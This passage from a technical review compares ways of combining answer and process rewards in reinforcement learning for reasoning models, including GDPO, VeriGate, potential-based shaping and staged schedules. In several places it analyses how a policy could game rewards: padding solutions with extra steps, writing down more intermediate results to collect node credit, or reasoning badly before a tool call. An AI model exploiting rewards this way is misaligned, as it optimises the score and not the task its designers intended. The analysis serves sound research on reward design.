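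With a 1.5-billion-parameter model and eight rollouts per question, PROGRS scored 74.9% on MATH-500. Answer-only DAPO scored 68.4% with the same number of rollouts and 69.7% with twice as many. Without the subtraction, PROGRS scored 67.8%, slightly below answer-only DAPO.

Rezaei Ravari and colleagues argue that the subtraction reduces noise in the update without changing its average. That would be true if they subtracted the same amount from every rollout in the group, but they subtract it only from the wrong ones. Those rollouts' raw scores averaged about 0.56, so the subtraction widens the gap between right and wrong answers by about 0.56 times the process weight, in effect adding an extra reward for the answer. Another of their runs, which subtracted a single group average from all the rollouts, supports this reading. With groups of four, its MATH-500 accuracy was 63.8%, against 74.1%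 for PROGRS with the same group size. A plain sum with a heavier answer weight might have done as well as PROGRS, and would be a useful control.

### Normalising each reward separately

Adding rewards before normalising them can also hide differences between rollouts. *GDPO* (Liu, Dong and colleagues, 2026) gives an example with two rollouts and two rewards that are each 0 or 1. If one rollout earns neither reward, the advantages are −1 and +1 whether the other earns one reward or both, although earning both is better evidence that the rollout is worth reinforcing.

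GDPO normalises each reward within the group first and then adds the results:

$$A_i = \sum_k w_k\,\frac{r_{k,i}-\mu_k}{\sigma_k},$$

where $r_{k,i}$ is rollout $i$'s score on reward $k$. The two cases now give −1 and +1, and −2 and +2. A last step rescales the advantages across the whole batch of questions, so that adding more rewards doesn't make the updates larger. Without it, some runs failed to converge.

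A more important effect appears in a group of four rollouts. Suppose one is right but too long, two are wrong but short, and one is wrong and too long.

| Rollout | Right | Short | Sum, then normalise | GDPO, before rescaling |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 0 | +0.58 | +0.73 |
| 2 | 0 | 1 | +0.58 | +0.42 |
| 3 | 0 | 1 | +0.58 | +0.42 |
| 4 | 0 | 0 | −1.73 | −1.58 |

Summing the rewards before normalizing them gives a right answer no more credit than a short wrong one. GDPO ranks the right answer higher because fewer rollouts are right than short, and dividing each reward by its standard deviation gives rarer successes more credit. It still reinforces the two short wrong answers, so it does not replace a gate.

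Separate normalisation doesn't recover every lost difference, either. If three rollouts earn 1, 1 and 0 on one reward and 0, 0 and 1 on the other, every total is 1 and the two sets of normalised scores are exact opposites. With equal weights they add up to zero, so GDPO has no more signal than GRPO, although Liu and colleagues suggest that separate normalisation helps in this case.

GDPO mostly did better in the tests. The first task was calling software tools, with one reward for the right call and another for the right format. Over five runs with a 1.5-billion-parameter model, average accuracy was 32.8% with GDPO and 30.2% with GRPO, and the share of correctly formatted outputs was 80.7% with GDPO and 76.3% with GRPO. Removing the division by the standard deviation from GRPO also keeps the weight from cancelling, but that version reached 29.3% accuracy and never learned the format.

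The second task was mathematics, with one reward for the right answer and another for staying within 4,000 tokens. The table gives the results on the 2024 AIME for a seven-billion-parameter version of DeepSeek-R1. Before training, the model scored 55.4% and went over the limit in 85.6% of its responses.

| Length reward | GRPO accuracy | GRPO over limit | GDPO accuracy | GDPO over limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
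| For any short response | 50.2% | 2.1% | 53.1% | 0.2% |
| Only if the answer is right | 53.3% | 29.2% | 57.7% | 12.3% |

With the ungated length reward, both GRPO and GDPO left the model less accurate than before training. The policy learned to give short responses within about 100 steps but lost accuracy, which never fully recovered. Gating the length reward raised accuracy by 3.1 points with GRPO and 4.6 with GDPO, so on this test gating improved accuracy at least as much as changing the normalisation did, though it also led to more long responses.

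Lowering the weight on the length reward was a poor substitute for gating it. Cutting the weight from 1 to 0.75 or 0.5 changed the share of overlong AIME responses by at most 1.3 points, and only a weight of 0.25 clearly loosened the limit. Cancelling weights can't fully explain this, because GDPO's weights don't cancel and it showed the same insensitivity. Liu and colleagues attribute it to difficulty, arguing that a policy will maximize an easy reward almost regardless of its weight. After they gated the length reward, lowering its weight loosened the limit steadily, as a designer would expect.

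None of these rewards scored reasoning. A program can check format, length and program crashes (the third reward in a set of coding experiments) exactly. A learned judge's scores are noisier, and normalising them separately scales small differences up to the same size as large ones in every group. This happens even in groups where the answers differ, where normalising the summed reward would have kept the judge's scores in proportion. The weight on the judge's reward limits this effect but doesn't remove the noise.

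### A process score for groups with no right answer

VeriGate, the method that Agrawal and colleagues propose, turns the usual gate around. If a group contains both right and wrong answers, the update is ordinary answer-only GRPO. If every answer is right, there is no update from the reward. Only when every answer is wrong does the PRM take over. Each step then gets the sum of the PRM's scores from that step to the end,

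$$c_{i,j} = \sum_{k \ge j} r_{i,k},$$

and the method normalises these sums over all the steps in the group.

They trained Qwen2.5 models with 1.5 billion and 7 billion parameters, using eight rollouts per question. The table shows the smaller model's average accuracy over six mathematics benchmarks.

| Training | Average accuracy |
|---|---|
| Answer-only GRPO | 24.8% |
| Dr. GRPO, a variant of answer-only GRPO | 26.6% |
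| PRM only, one score per solution | 10.0% |
| PRM only, step by step | 21.7% |
| PRM when all answers are wrong, one score per solution | 26.7% |
| VeriGate: PRM when all answers are wrong, step by step | 27.8% |

Even the crude version worked once the PRM was restricted to groups without a right answer, gaining almost 17 points. Scoring step by step added about one more point. So a PRM that ruins training as the whole reward can be harmless, and perhaps useful, when it is used only where the answer check gives no signal.

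It is less clear how useful VeriGate is. The paper's abstract reports improvements of about 20% and 12% for the two models, but these are averages of relative gains, and the first figure comes largely from a jump from 15.1% to 27.7% on one benchmark. VeriGate beat GRPO by 3.0 percentage points with the smaller model and 1.6 with the larger one. Dr. GRPO, which needs no PRM, came within 1.2 points of VeriGate.

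The ablation without the gate also removes the answer check, so it doesn't compare VeriGate with a mixture of answer and process scores. To test a mixture, Agrawal and colleagues added the answer score, at weights from 0 to 1, to the process score of every step. Raising the weight brought no consistent improvement and sometimes lowered accuracy. But because they added the answer score at every step, a right answer reached in ten steps can receive ten times as much of it as a right answer reached in one. A fairer comparison would use the weighted sum that most designers would try, which adds the answer score only once.

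VeriGate's own step sums raise a similar worry. Take two wrong solutions, one with two steps and one with four, where every step scores 0.5. Summing the scores from each step to the end gives 1 and 0.5 for the short solution, and 2, 1.5, 1 and 0.5 for the long one. After normalisation, the opening step gets −0.16 in the short solution and +1.72 in the long one, although no step is better than any other. Agrawal and colleagues prove that a policy can't gain by shifting or scaling all the sums in a group by the same amounts. The proof doesn't cover padding one solution with extra steps, and they also found that wrong solutions with high PRM scores tended to be longer. In the smaller runs, responses were limited to 512 tokens, which left the policy little room to pad.

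### Potential-based shaping

A gate or a sum changes what the policy is training for. Potential-based shaping, which came up earlier as a way to use changes in success rate, promises step feedback without that. The designer chooses a function $\Phi$, the potential, that scores any partial response $s$. Each step earns the change it makes:

$$f_t = \gamma\,\Phi(s_{t+1}) - \Phi(s_t),$$

where the discount factor $\gamma$ is at most 1. Over a response of $T$ steps, the terms in the middle cancel, or telescope:

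$$\sum_{t=0}^{T-1} \gamma^t f_t = \gamma^T\,\Phi(s_T) - \Phi(s_0).$$

The last term, $\Phi(s_0)$, depends only on the question. If the potential of a finished response is always zero, the sum is the same for every response to that question, so no policy can increase it.

That is also why shaping has no effect under ordinary GRPO. GRPO gives each rollout one total reward and subtracts the group mean, which removes anything that all the rollouts share. Suppose the potential in the library example is the fraction of the five steps that are sound so far. Rollout C gets 0.2 for each of its three sound steps and nothing for the other two. If the potential then drops to zero at the end, C loses that 0.6, so its shaping total is 0, as is every other rollout's. The advantages are +1, +1, −1 and −1, the same as without shaping. If the potential doesn't drop, C keeps its 0.6, which is its process score,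 and the reward is an ordinary weighted sum with a different goal.

Shaping can still help if each token is credited only with the reward that comes after it. With $\gamma = 1$ and a final potential of zero, the remaining shaping rewards sum to $-\Phi(s_t)$. For C this sum is 0 at the first step and −0.6 at the fourth, where the addition went wrong, so the penalty falls near the mistake. But this requires a separate advantage for each step, which plain GRPO doesn't compute.

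Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Characterizing, Evaluating, and Optimizing Complex Reasoning*, claim the benefit of shaping for a gated reward,

$$r = a\,(1-\alpha+\alpha q),$$

where $q$ is a learned score between 0 and 1 for the quality of the reasoning. With $\alpha = 0.2$, a right answer earns between 0.8 and 1 and a wrong answer earns nothing. They state a theorem that this reward has exactly the same set of optimal policies as the answer check alone.

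The theorem is false as stated. Suppose two policies always answer correctly, but the first policy's reasoning scores 0.5 and the second's scores 0.9. The answer check gives both the maximum of 1, while the gated reward gives them 0.90 and 0.98, so the first is no longer optimal. Any reward that encourages better reasoning must score these two policies differently.

The proof goes wrong at the end of the response. It uses $q$ as the potential when the final answer is right and zero when it is wrong. The potential of a finished right answer is then not zero, and the term that doesn't cancel is the bonus itself. Partway through a response, this potential also depends on an answer that the policy hasn't given yet.

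Any right answer earns more than any wrong one, so a policy that could maximize its reward on each question separately would always give a right answer where one existed. Real policies share their parameters across questions, so improving the response to one question can worsen the response to another. Suppose one policy is right 90% of the time with reasoning that scores 0.5, and another is right 85% of the time with perfect reasoning. Their average rewards are 0.81 and 0.85, so training would favor the less accurate policy.

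Zhang and colleagues trained their scorer on 103,000 pairs of solutions, all with right answers, so that it would learn to judge how well organised and efficient the reasoning was rather than whether it succeeded. Across three models of 1.5 to eight billion parameters, adding the score raised average accuracy by 2.0 to 3.8 points on mathematics and by 2.1 to 3.9 points on science and general reasoning, and increased computing time by about 11%. Using an existing PRM in the same formula produced smaller gains in every case. The cancelling weight helps explain how a term worth at most 0.2 could have this effect, because in any group with only right answers, only that term distinguished one solution from another.

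A reward can also resemble shaping without being neutral. *TACO* (Feng, Wu and colleagues, 2026) trains an agent that writes code to crop or enlarge an image. It has the agent answer before and after the code runs, scores each answer +1 or −1, and rewards the difference. It normalises this reward separately from the reward for the final answer.

Feng and colleagues point out that an agent gains nothing by writing its conclusion early, since that raises both scores equally. The agent could instead reason badly until it has used its tool, which looks more dangerous. Suppose all four rollouts end with the right answer, but two were wrong before the code ran. Those two earn 2 and the other two earn 0, so the tool reward favours the pair that had not worked out the answer and discourages the reasoning of the pair that had.

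### Process first, answer later

In *ConsensusBench*, Yan, Tan and colleagues (2026) ran the most useful comparison of a schedule with a fixed mixture. They collected correct solutions to each problem from several strong models and had one model pick out the recurring intermediate results, such as formulas or values. These are the problem's *nodes*. The 3,870 training problems have an average of 7.6 nodes each, and a program checks what share of them appears in a response.

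They tried three ways to use that share, $n$, alongside the answer score $a$. The first is a fixed mixture, $0.5a + 0.5n$. The second takes the larger of $a$ and $n$, so nodes count only when the answer is wrong. A wrong answer that covers every node then earns 1, like a right one, so the answer doesn't quite have the priority described in the paper. The third, a staged schedule, rewards only nodes during the first pass through the data and only answers after that.

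| Model and algorithm | Test | Answer only | Fixed mixture | Larger of the two | Nodes, then answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4B, GRPO | MATH-500 | 54.4% | 59.0% | 59.2% | 62.4% |
| 4B, GRPO | GSM8K | 92.1% | 92.8% | 92.6% | 83.0% |
| 4B, DAPO | MATH-500 | 58.4% | 60.6% | 59.6% | 66.6% |
| 4B, DAPO | GSM8K | 92.3% | 92.8% | 92.9% | 93.3% |
| 8B, GRPO | MATH-500 | 76.0% | 73.2% | 74.4% | 76.6% |
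| 8B, GRPO | GSM8K | 79.1% | 84.0% | 88.1% | 88.7% |
| 8B, DAPO | MATH-500 | 70.6% | 70.8% | 76.4% | 77.6% |
| 8B, DAPO | GSM8K | 87.1% | 87.0% | 90.6% | 91.2% |

The schedule beat the fixed mixture in seven of the eight rows, by 3.4 to 6.8 points on MATH-500. In the eighth, it scored 9.8 points lower than the mixture on GSM8K, the easier test. The results seem to come from single runs, and something other than reasoning is affecting them, because the larger model did worse than the smaller one on GSM8K under every GRPO reward except the schedule. Yan and colleagues attribute this to training problems that were too hard to prepare the model for easy ones. The fact that the schedule won in seven rows is better evidence for it than the size of any single win.

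Response lengths suggest why the schedule did better. On the easiest of three difficulty groups in MATH-500, the smaller model trained with answer-only DAPO wrote 357 tokens on average. With the fixed mixture it wrote 2,219 tokens and was no more accurate. With the schedule it wrote 502 tokens and was seven points more accurate. The program looks for nodes anywhere in a response, so a policy can raise its score by writing down more results. The fixed mixture rewards this until training ends, while the schedule stops after one pass. The schedule may therefore help more by removing a reward that the policy had begun to exploit than by teaching the steps first.

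Another remedy would be to credit subproblems in sequence, so that a result counts only if all the earlier ones are right. Suppose the checkpoints for the library question are the opening stock, the purchases, the withdrawals and the total. The lucky rollout B has the first and the last, so it gets two out of four if order is ignored but only one if results are counted in sequence. C gets three either way. The rule would make it harder to earn credit for scattered correct numbers, but it would also penalize a valid solution that worked out the net change before looking up the opening stock. Yan and colleagues count nodes in any order in all three rewards, so their ablations don't test this rule.

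### Answer first, with the process weight rising

*Social-R1* (Wu, Lei and colleagues, 2026) used the opposite order. Its models answer multiple-choice questions about what people in a story believe, want or feel. In one story, a robot lives underground and has never seen the sky or a human. It spins slowly in place, and the model has to say what the robot is imitating. One model trained with answer-only rewards picked a dancer. The right answer is a glowing mushroom, the only option the robot could have seen.

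One process score, $S$, checks that the reasoning moves in order from the cues in the story to a response, and another, $C$, checks that each stage is faithful to the story. The total reward is

$$R = F\,L\,\big(2a + \tau\,w(t)\,(S + C)\big), \qquad w(t) = 1 + \gamma\,\frac{t}{T},$$

where $F$ is the format score, $L$ penalises repetition and unsuitable length, $\tau$ and $\gamma$ are constants, and $t/T$ is the fraction of training completed. The answer keeps its weight of 2 throughout while the process weight grows. Wu and colleagues intend the answer to dominate early, so that training settles down before the process scores gain influence.

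How far it dominates depends on the constants. If both constants were 1, a wrong answer with perfect reasoning would start with a reward of 2, the same as a right answer with worthless reasoning, and end with a reward of 4. The formula does not make the process scores depend on whether the answer is right.

Compared with the answer-only reward, the full reward raised average accuracy on eight benchmarks from 63.3% to 68.8% for a four-billion-parameter model and from 70.0% to 72.7% for an eight-billion-parameter model. Removing either of the two process scores, or the length term, lowered the larger model's accuracy by 2.3 to 2.6 points, nearly the whole gain. These ablations show that the components are useful together. They don't test the schedule, because every run with process scores used the same rising weights.

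### Order, weights and the point at which to switch

Only one of these experiments compares a schedule with a fixed mixture, and it tests only one order. Yan and colleagues switched from rewarding nodes to rewarding answers after the first pass because by then the policy covered many nodes but gave few right answers. They didn't try switching earlier or later, or rewarding answers first. A run in the reverse order would distinguish between the two explanations for their result. If learning the steps first helps, the reverse order should lose most of the gain. It should also lose if the policy was exploiting the node reward, but then responses should get longer in the second half, when the policy begins collecting nodes. A run that dropped the node reward from the fixed mixture halfway through would also help distinguish the two.

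A run with a constant weight on the process score is the natural control for Social-R1. Under GRPO, however, the process score would still gain influence as more groups contained only right answers. Raising the weight would increase that influence further in groups with both right and wrong answers, but would have no effect in groups where the answers were all right or all wrong. To keep the influence of the process score constant, the control would have to normalise the process and answer scores separately.

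The evidence suggests choosing the formula for combining rewards first, then setting moderate weights. Yan and colleagues found that their fixed mixture did about equally well over a broad range of weights and suffered only near the extremes of all answer or all process. Liu and colleagues could halve the weight on length with little effect. Weights can still matter, however, since a heavier process weight sharply reduced accuracy in *SCRIBE*. Choosing between a sum and a gate had clearer effects than fine adjustments to the weight, and the better choice depends on what the policy can already do. Among the search agents, rewarding evidence in failed attempts helped only those that could hardly search to begin with.

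That suggests switching rewards when the mix of right and wrong answers within groups changes, rather than after a set number of steps. While most groups contain no right answer, only a process score provides a training signal, so VeriGate's rule or a first stage on nodes makes sense. Once most groups contain both right and wrong answers, the answer check can be the main reward. When most groups contain only right answers, a designer who wants only right answers can stop training or find harder questions. A designer who also wants sound reasoning has to bring back the process score to break ties, and should keep that stage short, as DeepSeek did by using preference rewards only in the last 400 steps.
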